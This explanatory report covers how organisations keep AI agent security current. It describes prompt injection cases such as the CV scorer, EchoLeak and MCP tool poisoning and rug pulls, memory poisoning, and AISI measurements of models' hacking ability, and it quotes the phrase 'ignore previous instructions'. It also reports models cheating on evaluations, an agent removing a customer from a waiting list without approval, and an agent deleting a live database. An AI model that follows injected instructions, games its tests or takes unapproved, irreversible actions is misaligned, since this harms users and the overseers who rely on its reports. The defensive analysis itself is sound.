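# Keeping AI agent security current as attacks, frameworks and capabilities change

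## What has to be kept up to date, and why it is hard

AI agent security is the part of computer security that deals with AI agents, which are software systems in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, plan travel and move records between systems. To do this, an agent reads material from outside the organisation, holds passwords or access keys, and changes things on other systems. A defence for such agents includes a list of the agents in use and what each is allowed to access, rules that block or flag certain actions, tests that show whether the rules work, records for investigators, and a plan for when an agent does something it should not. Each of these depends on assumptions about which models, software and attacks exist, and those assumptions can go out of date while the defence is in use.

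### The parts of an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. A slightly narrower definition is more useful for security work: an AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text.

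A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. Actions such as opening a file or sending a message are carried out by the software around it, usually called the agent framework or harness. The framework builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps its memory. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The framework assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the programmer's request and a description of each available tool. The model's output then contains a tool call, which is a request that the framework run a function, command or query. In this case, the call might be to open the test file. The framework opens the file, adds its contents to the prompt and runs the model again. The next outputs may contain calls for a search, then an edit, then another run of the test. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead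 of a tool call, or when the framework reaches a limit on time or steps.

Memory is text from earlier steps or sessions that the framework stores and puts back into later prompts. It lets an agent continue long tasks, but it also lets a false or hostile statement influence the agent long after the source is gone. Credentials are the passwords, keys and certificates the framework uses to show other systems that it is allowed to make a request. A mail server that receives a valid key sends the message, regardless of what text led to the tool call.

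An agent does not always take the same steps when given the same request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, attributes this to randomness in the model's output and differences in the surrounding text. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a job. A team that has watched an agent complete a task once therefore knows only part of what it may do the next time.

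Many agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol first published by Anthropic. Anthropic's documentation page, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, compares it to a USB-C port, one standard socket for many devices. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) explains the mechanism using a travel assistant as an example. When a user asks for a trip abroad, the model's output specifies the information it needs. An MCP client inside the application turns this output into protocol messages, and an MCP server passes each message to the right tool, such as a flight search or a list of visa rules. The results return by the same route and are added to the model's prompt.

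Users usually approve an MCP server once, when they connect it. The NSA warns that a server can often change its capabilities or its access to data later without a new approval. In one demonstration the agency describes, researchers built a malicious server that advertised a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use, so the user had approved only the harmless version. The server then caused the agent's software to expose messages from a WhatsApp account, which the user had connected through a separate, trusted server.

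### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads while doing its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that asks a model to score each CV against the requirements for a job. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, and if the attack works, the recruiter sees an ordinary approval.

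The title refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which keep visitors' input separate from commands so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. The recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV both arrive as text, and the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. Developers train models to give priority to their operators' instructions, and they mark outside text as data. This makes attacks harder, but David C doubts that such methods will ever remove the problem. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged person tricks into acting for them, and to limit the damage it can do.

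Manipulating a CV scorer leads to one undeserved interview, but manipulating an agent with tools can do more damage. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions, and an email agent that follows them collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. This attack requires an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities blocks the attack but makes the agent less useful, as when an email agent can no longer read mail from strangers.

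### What existing security tools record

Most large organisations already run several systems that produce telemetry, the records that systems emit about their own activity.

- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on a computer that records processes, files and connections and flags suspicious patterns. Its makers built it to find malware and intruders on laptops and servers.
- Security information and event management (SIEM) collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules over them. An analyst can use it to connect a strange login on one system with a large download from another.
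- Data loss prevention (DLP) inspects files, messages and uploads for sensitive content, such as payment card numbers, and records or blocks attempts to send it out.
- A network proxy stands between an organisation's computers and the internet. It records which machine or user contacted which address, and when.
- Identity systems hold accounts and permissions, and record who logged in, from where, and to which application.

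Engineers designed these tools around people and conventional programs. When applied to an agent, they tend to record system events without the reasons for them. The semantic gap is this missing link between what an agent was asked or decided to do and the system events that followed.

### Static policies and point solutions

A static policy is a security rule that changes only at scheduled reviews. A filter that blocks every document containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is an example. David C advises against relying on such filters because an attacker can phrase the same request in many other ways.

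A point solution is a product that addresses one kind of attack or one layer of a system, such as a scanner that checks incoming documents for injected instructions. The scanner may do that job well and still do nothing about a stolen access key or an agent that misreads its task. Attackers also study products, and an attack designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. A scanner's good results against last year's known attacks are weak evidence of how well it will handle an adaptive one.

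A fixed rule can remain useful if it does not depend on details that are likely to change, such as an attacker's phrasing or a protocol's message format. For example, a rule that lets a support agent send email only to the address on the customer's own record is as static as the phrase filter, but it limits what the agent can do, so it holds however the attack is worded. In SecurityWeek's *Rethinking Security for Agentic AI*, Etay Maor, an executive at the security vendor Cato Networks, argues for moving from static policy enforcement to controlling behaviour as it happens. His employer has a commercial interest in that shift, and his proposal still keeps fixed limits alongside live monitoring.

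### A mismatch of schedules

Models, agent frameworks and attack methods change within weeks or months, while budgets, contracts, audits and written policies commonly run for a year or more. Few organisations could rewrite their contracts nearly as fast as the technology changes. Researchers often express the speed of technical change as a doubling time, which is how long a measured quantity, such as the length of task a model can complete, takes to double.

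The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed the opening exchange between client and server and the session identifier that linked a series of requests (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth release of the specification, less than two years after the first. A security team might have written a rule in January that groups an agent's requests by session identifier and raises an alarm when one session touches too many records. Once the agent's developers move to the new version, the rule has no identifier to group by and can no longer raise an alarm, but an auditor in November could still confirm that it is switched on, as the policy requires.

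The same release can also help defenders, because it requires each request over the web to include the method and tool names in its headers, where a gateway can check them without opening the message body. A team benefits only if it rewrites its gateway rules to use these headers.

The maintainers have also adopted a formal deprecation policy under which any feature they mark for removal will keep working for at least twelve months. That gives organisations that plan yearly a fair chance to prepare. However, the policy doesn't bind model developers or attackers, and release dates can change. On the Model Context Protocol roadmap, the target for the next version has moved from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

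Executives have reacted to the mismatch in different ways. Axios' *Blink and your AI security playbook is out of date*, from June 2025, described security leaders discarding playbooks only a year or two old. Kyle Hanslovan, chief executive of the security company Huntress, told the outlet that his firm made decisions about AI six weeks at a time. He thought even that was probably too long, but he also worried about "whiplash". John Flynn, a vice president of security at Google DeepMind, was calmer. He regarded prompt injection and agents' permissions as new, but much of the rest as an extension of known practice, since a security team still has to decide which data an agent may read and how securely it logs in. These interviews show only what a few well-placed people thought. But if Flynn is right that much of a defence carries over, an organisation can reserve its quick reviews for the parts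 tied to a particular model, protocol version or attack.

The mismatch can also arise within a single day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that receives broad access at start-up, partly through a third-party scheduling component. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps using stored permission decisions, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should require a fresh check at every request. As with the yearly policy, the flaw is that a decision stays in force after the conditions behind it have changed.

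### Valid accounts and approved software

Quicker reviews would not solve a second problem, which is that an agent acts through valid accounts and approved software. Security tools look for signs of a conventional intruder, such as an unknown program or a login from an unusual place. An agent that follows an injected instruction may use the same account and program as on any other day.

The agencies illustrate this with a procurement agent that has wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its owner checked the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. These actions are logged under a trusted agent's identity, so they look legitimate and are discovered late. The Frontier Model Forum treats agents inside an organisation as possible insider threats, a term normally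 used for people who misuse authorised access, deliberately or not. It adds that common login standards are designed for predictable software and a single identifiable party behind each request. They are poorly suited to an agent that works for one person while reading text from another.

Harm of this kind does not require an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system's rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted a booking but had not explicitly approved this way of getting it, and the agent could not reverse the removal. Changes to bookings and waiting lists are routine in such a system, so a record of the changes alone may not show that something went wrong.

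### A company with 200 agents

A hypothetical company with 200 agents illustrates both problems. Some are coding agents on developers' laptops, where they read source code, run commands and use the developers' accounts. Another is a customer support agent hosted by a software vendor. It reads tickets and customer records and can send email. Anyone can write a ticket, so this agent combines untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. The company manages the laptops itself, but it can see the vendor's system only as far as the vendor allows, and the vendor may replace the model behind the agent mid-contract. The company reviews its security policy once a year.

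A ticket arrives with hidden instructions for the support agent to email other customers' details to an outside address. If the agent complies, it sends the email from its authorized account through the approved mail service, after reading the kind of document it was deployed to read.

To prepare for such a ticket, the company first has to measure how fast the threat is changing, since that determines how often everything else needs review. It also needs to follow each new attack technique from the first report to a working defence. Whether a technique matters depends on which agents the company has, so it must find them and learn what its existing tools record about them. It can then try to trace an action back to the instruction that caused it. Next, it runs tests against attackers who adapt and uses the results to help choose controls that can keep working when the model or framework changes.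 Some attacks and plain mistakes will get past those controls, so the company has to know how it will respond when an agent acts outside its task. Finally, it puts these decisions into a security plan that it expects to revise.

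## Measuring how fast the threat is changing

No single figure measures how fast attacks on AI agents are changing, but the company with 200 agents can track several partial measures: the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, their results against simulated networks, how quickly attackers exploit newly published software flaws, and how quickly the agents' own software changes. Each covers only part of the danger to the company, and some become useless when a planner projects them over the life of a contract.

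### Task length

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, in some cases before their developers release them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets out the method the institute uses to measure how long a hacking task a model can complete without help. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, however long the model takes. The institute has a suite of self-contained problems in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, for example in a web application. Its staff timed human experts on over a third of the problems and used expert estimates for the rest. They use a model's success rate across the suite to calculate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, which researchers call the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon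 of 16 minutes.

AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025, then 4.7 months in February 2026 for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) first appeared. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did far better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

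Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a factor of 30, or almost five doublings, which would take roughly 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. However, six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them.

The suite is also becoming too easy for the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it cannot show where a model that solves nearly everything would begin to fail. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep results comparable over time. Without that cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. An attacker with money can use more tokens, so the published horizons understate what the models can do. In later work listed on its blog, AISI found that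 raising such caps also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If evaluators miss a case, the model gets credit for a skill it did not use.

Other groups have reached broadly similar rates. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering, and AISI used its results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The safety research firm Lyptus Research tested hacking tasks with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm estimated a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.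 Lyptus based its work on METR's method, so any flaw in that method would affect both estimates.

### From a doubling time to a plan

A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over a plan of T months. If the doubling time is eight months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, over a twelve-month plan. The table applies the formula to four of the estimates above.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 6 months | Growth over 12 months | Growth over 36 months |
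|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 80 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 202 times |
| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 months | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 380 times |

AISI made its two estimates three months apart. Over six months, they differ by a factor of about 1.4, which hardly matters for most decisions. The factor grows to about two after a year and about nine after three years. If the best model today can do tasks that take an expert one hour, the best model in three years would do tasks that take 23 hours on the November estimate, or 202 hours (about five working weeks) on the February one. A company that signs a three-year contract for a monitoring product would face very different attackers depending on which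 estimate is right.

Better data from the same period would not narrow this gap much. When AISI recalculated the February figure with one model left out at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is stable enough to describe the past, but over 36 months its two ends give growth of about 440 times and 147 times. Either would put task lengths well beyond the longest tasks anyone has used to test the models.

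AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The curve is based on a few models, and the next two released did not fit it. Progress could just as well slow down. A planner can reasonably use a doubling time to argue that a year-old assessment needs redoing, or to compare a cautious and a fast case over the next six to twelve months. For a three-year budget, it is better to leave the doubling time out and ask which spending would be worthwhile in both cases.

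### Attacks on simulated networks

Most tasks in AISI's suite test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance of a corporate network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

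A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and from about 26% to 88% for 6. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the model had improved. Both versions had the same name, so a company that reassesses its defences only when a developer announces a new model could miss such a change.

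The Last Ones was an easy target in several respects. The model started with network access, faced no defenders or defensive software, and was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators and endpoint protection on its machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their goal was to recover the hash (a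 scrambled form) of the password for the research area's administrator account.

Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in some headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

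AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The institute spent five months building it, but *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that it was solved the first time it was used. AISI's staff test AI models for a living, often with early access, so a company's own planners are unlikely to forecast better.

The conditions again favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The range ran automated endpoint protection, but no security team or AI system responded to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks larger budgets,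 better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

### From capability to risk

The risk to a company depends on a model's time horizon, but also on who can use the model and what they want, what the company has left exposed, and how soon its staff would notice an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a caution about the Zero Energy results from Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He said they do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

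Attacks on agents are often short, which makes task length an even looser guide. The hidden instructions in the support ticket are a few sentences that a person can write in minutes. A model that can work through a 20-hour intrusion helps an attacker little there, although it could write and test many more versions of the ticket. So there is no reason to expect successful injections to double when time horizons do. Longer horizons matter more after an injection succeeds, because the company's own agents have them too, and a coding agent that can work unaided for longer can do more damage before anyone checks what it is doing.

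Risk depends on who can access a model as well as on what it can do. Developers can monitor and restrict a model that runs on their own servers, but they lose that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as restricted models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Help Net Security reported that Haigh, using a gap of four to six months, expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

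This lag is easier for planners to use than a doubling time because it turns an existing test result into a rough date without assuming how far the frontier will move next. If the lag stays near its recent length, whatever the best restricted model can do at the start of a one-year plan will be available without restrictions before the plan ends. However, the estimate comes from very few models, and the lag can widen if a leading developer stops publishing its weights.

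Developers' announcements are a poor substitute for these measurements. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. A planner who relied on the publicity would have treated two similar models very differently.

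### From a published flaw to an attack

When a developer publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers can study the fix and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Time-to-exploit is the average number of days between the release of a fix and the first known attack that uses the flaw. Some studies count from public disclosure instead, which can give a different result. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. These figures predate the models above, so they don't measure the models' effect, but they show that the interval was already shrinking quickly. A company setting a deadline should use figures from a current edition.

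The average time to exploitation includes only flaws that attackers used, and attackers never use most flaws. It also misses recently disclosed flaws that attackers will exploit later, so the latest year tends to look faster than it will once those flaws are counted. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a fix exists, which makes the interval negative. No patching schedule helps then, and the company has to rely on limits to what the affected system can reach.

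The figure is most useful when compared with the company's own patching time. If attacks begin on day five and the company installs fixes on day 14, it is exposed for nine days. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as the gateways through which staff connect from home. Haigh now advises patching within hours. The vendor installs fixes for the support agent, so the company can only ask how long that takes and put a limit in the contract.

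The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, of flaws that it has evidence attackers have used. The list helps defenders decide what to fix first. It is less useful for measuring how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, because each entry shows the date CISA added the flaw, which may be well after the first attack.

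### Changes in the agents' software

The maintainers of MCP name each version of the specification by its date, so the rate of change is easy to calculate. The five versions are dated 5 November 2024, 26 March 2025, 18 June 2025, 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026. The gaps between them are 141, 84, 160 and 245 days, or a little over five months on average. If the next version is released on its current target date of 30 March 2027, the gap will again be 245 days.

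New versions of the protocol have become less frequent, with three in 2025 and only one in 2026, while the models' hacking ability has grown faster. But the 2026 version removed the session identifier that some monitoring rules depended on, so the number of versions is a poor measure of the work they cause. The team learns more by listing which of its rules and tools depend on each part of the protocol, then checking that list against the changes in every new version.

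A team can also count the published vulnerabilities in the agent frameworks and MCP servers it uses. Public databases give each one an identifier and a date, so the team can compare totals from quarter to quarter. The total may rise because the code got worse, because more people use it or because more researchers are looking for flaws. It is therefore weak evidence of growing danger, but a good measure of workload. If the total rises from four in one quarter to twelve in the next, and each fix takes a day to test and install, the team needs eight more working days.

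### Old weaknesses and stolen passwords

None of these measures shows how intruders usually get in. Verizon's report covered breaches between November 2023 and October 2024. Excluding errors and misuse by staff, 22% of breaches began with stolen or misused credentials and 20% with an exploited vulnerability. Neither method requires an AI model with a long time horizon. The data predate Mythos Preview and Astra, so they are a baseline, and the shares may have changed since.

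Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, cites security experts who think established security controls and policy choices can largely contain the threat from AI hacking. Johnson wrote in September, before the Zero Energy results, but they did not change the measures the NCSC recommends. Haigh still advised organisations to remove needless internet exposure, protect administrators' accounts, use passkeys and keep tested backups, and he acknowledged that none of this was new. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks while leaving attackers' goals largely unchanged.

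The new models also make familiar weaknesses easier to exploit. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding flaws. An unpatched server that a busy criminal would once have overlooked is a more likely target when AI can search overnight at little cost. That supports Haigh's view that what has changed is the urgency. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. In June the cyber agencies of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

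For the company with 200 agents, much of the urgent work is therefore ordinary. For example, an attacker could steal an access key that a developer left in a coding agent's settings file. The company can revoke that key today without knowing whether the doubling time is eight months or four.

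## Following a new attack technique from first report to working defence

Some reports describe attacks that nobody considered when setting up a company's controls. The company with 200 agents needs a fixed process for handling these reports, usually called an intake procedure. Someone gathers the reports and judges the quality of the evidence. The team then checks whether the technique applies to its own agents and reproduces it somewhere safe. If the attack works, the team writes a detection for it or removes whatever the attack depends on. The team also adds a regression test, which repeats the attack after later changes to check that the defence still works, and records its decisions.

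Many new techniques are variants of older ones, so staff can check a report faster if they know the main types of attack and what each one needs to work.

### The main families of attack

Injection through email and documents became more dangerous with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. Copilot searches a company's email and files to answer employees' questions. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the attack works even if the employee never opens it. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search adds the email and internal documents to the model's prompt. The instructions lead the model to put confidential text into the address of an image, and the text leaves the company when the employee's browser loads it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers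 and said it knew of no affected customers. Other agents that search a mailbox and display outside images could have the same weakness.

An MCP server describes its tools in text that becomes part of the model's prompt. A poisoned tool description hides instructions in that text. In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs connected the coding agent Cursor to a server whose tool appeared only to add two numbers. Hidden text in the tool's description led Cursor to read files of access keys and pass their contents to the server as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input.

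In a second experiment, the malicious server's description made the agent use a separate, trusted email tool to send every message to the attacker. The malicious tool never had to run. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) describes the same weakness, in which a server can influence the model as soon as the agent's software requests its list of tools. Invariant published no success rates, so its experiments show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

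Invariant uses the term "rug pull" for the change after approval that the NSA warned about. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a finance team that approves an outside server for checking suppliers' bank details. A developer later alters the tool's description. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent attaches a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to its request, but the analyst sees a normal answer.

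People install add-ons, which can be packages, plugins or instruction files, to give an agent new abilities. A malicious add-on can contain ordinary malicious code as well as hidden instructions, so a team has to check for both. *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, an entry in a catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE, warns that the registries where people share add-ons may be largely unregulated, and gives the hub for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as one example. MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw in February and found that common techniques included prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. Configuration changes persist across sessions and affect every agent that shares the configuration file.

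Memory poisoning plants a hostile instruction in an agent's stored text, where it can affect later tasks, sometimes for other users. MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue (2026) gives the example of an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one malicious message can change how the agent responds to everyone else. TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions* reports that Microsoft warned of more than 50 web links with hidden instructions aimed at assistants' saved preferences.

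Attackers also use agents, and their victims may have none. In October 2026 MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). An attacker's agent can use familiar methods, so existing detections may still work, but defenders may have less time to respond.

### MCP tool poisoning, step by step

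Tool poisoning is useful for measuring delays because most of its stages have public dates. Invariant Labs published its demonstration on 1 April 2025, and Microsoft credits the firm with disclosing the technique first. On 9 April, Willison called the ability of one server to interfere with another "a huge issue".

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan*, dated 11 April 2025, followed almost at once and announced a free scanner that searches tool descriptions for hidden instructions. The scanner also stores a hash of each description, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text, so it can detect a rug pull without recognising the new wording as malicious. It sends tool names and descriptions to Invariant, which a company should consider before running it on private tools. A separate guide by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the security company Elastic gives detection examples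 for attacks through MCP tools.

The first malicious MCP server reported in use appeared more than five months after the scanner. A developer had copied a legitimate email library and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp. The copy worked normally for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The security company Koi found the change, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September.

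However, this server did not use tool poisoning. Its developer had added one line of code and, according to Koi, changed nothing else, so a scanner that compares descriptions would have found no difference. Invariant had also recommended pinning a server to an exact version so that updates do not install automatically. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe.

A documented server that did poison its descriptions took much longer to appear. Microsoft wrote on 30 June 2026 that attackers had used such techniques that year against a growing range of companies' agents, but it named no victims and gave no count. Six weeks later, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described a campaign whose server code was public. The server offered two harmless text tools. After an agent had made three calls, the server replaced its descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and keys and to hide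 the search from the user. On 10 August, one GitHub account proposed adding the server, or related files, to 23 software projects within 74 minutes. None had accepted the change through GitHub's normal process when Fogel checked, and he named no victims. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, so the technique may have been in use well before there was good public evidence of it.

The public catalogues took longer than the scanner to cover the technique. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, announced its list of the ten main risks to agents on 9 December 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The list includes agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, such as poisoned tools and servers. In February 2026, MITRE added a specific entry for publishing poisoned tools, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the vendor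 Vectra AI.

| Date | Event | Days since the first demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | Invariant Labs demonstrates tool poisoning | 0 |
| 11 April 2025 | Invariant Labs releases a scanner | 10 |
| 17 September 2025 | A developer releases the malicious version of postmark-mcp | 169 |
| 25 September 2025 | Koi reports it | 177 |
| 9 December 2025 | OWASP publishes its list for agents | 252 |
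| February 2026 | MITRE adds poisoned tools to ATLAS, as Vectra AI dates it | 306 to 333 |
| 10 August 2026 | The Deadbugz campaign begins | 496 |

A team that read the original report could have had a basic check in place within two weeks. A team that waited for a catalogue entry would have started at least eight months after the demonstration, and 75 days after the first malicious server was reported. An entry also does not always come with a defence. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive methods, uses files, records and other objects to link an attack to its defences. In an August 2026 copy, the page for MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* listed none of these objects.

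### Where to look for reports

Small security companies revealed both the demonstration and the first malicious server on their blogs, so a team has to follow some researchers directly. Catalogues help the team find what it missed and give different teams a shared vocabulary. Catalogues vary widely in how quickly they change and how much evidence supports each entry.

| Source | Speed | Coverage | Evidence |
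|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists | About once a year | Ten broad risks per list | Expert judgement, with incident data in the 2026 list for language models |
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly in 2026 | Specific techniques, with case studies | A rating for each technique |
| Vulnerability databases | Often the day of public disclosure | Flaws in particular products | Usually the affected versions and the maker's fix |
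| AI laboratories' threat reports | Weeks or months after an investigation | Misuse of the laboratory's own models | Internal records that outsiders cannot check |

In September 2026, OWASP revised its separate list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) says its contributors drew on thousands of real incidents. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency". Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, says expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. The incident data makes the ranking more credible, but it includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported.

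The list for agents needs more careful reading. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors illustrate the risks with named cases and describe them as the lived experience of early adopters. One case, EchoLeak, was a researchers' demonstration with no known victims. In another, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Both deserve attention, but only the second is evidence that the harm has happened outside a test.

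MITRE rates a technique as "feasible" if researchers have shown it can work, "demonstrated" if someone has used it against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter for these ratings, rapid reports on major incidents, and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Many of the entries for agents date from autumn 2025, when MITRE added techniques such as stealing credentials from an agent's configuration (*Updates*, 2025).

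In the July 2026 edition, MITRE rates data theft through an agent's tools as realized but memory poisoning only as demonstrated, despite the links Microsoft had warned about. A low rating can mean that attackers have not used a technique, or that nobody has added the incident yet. A team whose agent keeps long-term memory should not put off checking it because of the rating.

Vulnerability databases work best for flaws in software that the company can name. EchoLeak has an entry, CVE-2025-32711, but it appeared when Aim Labs publicly disclosed the flaw, months after Microsoft learned of it. Tool poisoning is harder to look up because it comes from how many products treat tool descriptions. Each affected product may have its own entry, or none, so a search for the technique's name could return nothing even though the company's agents are exposed.

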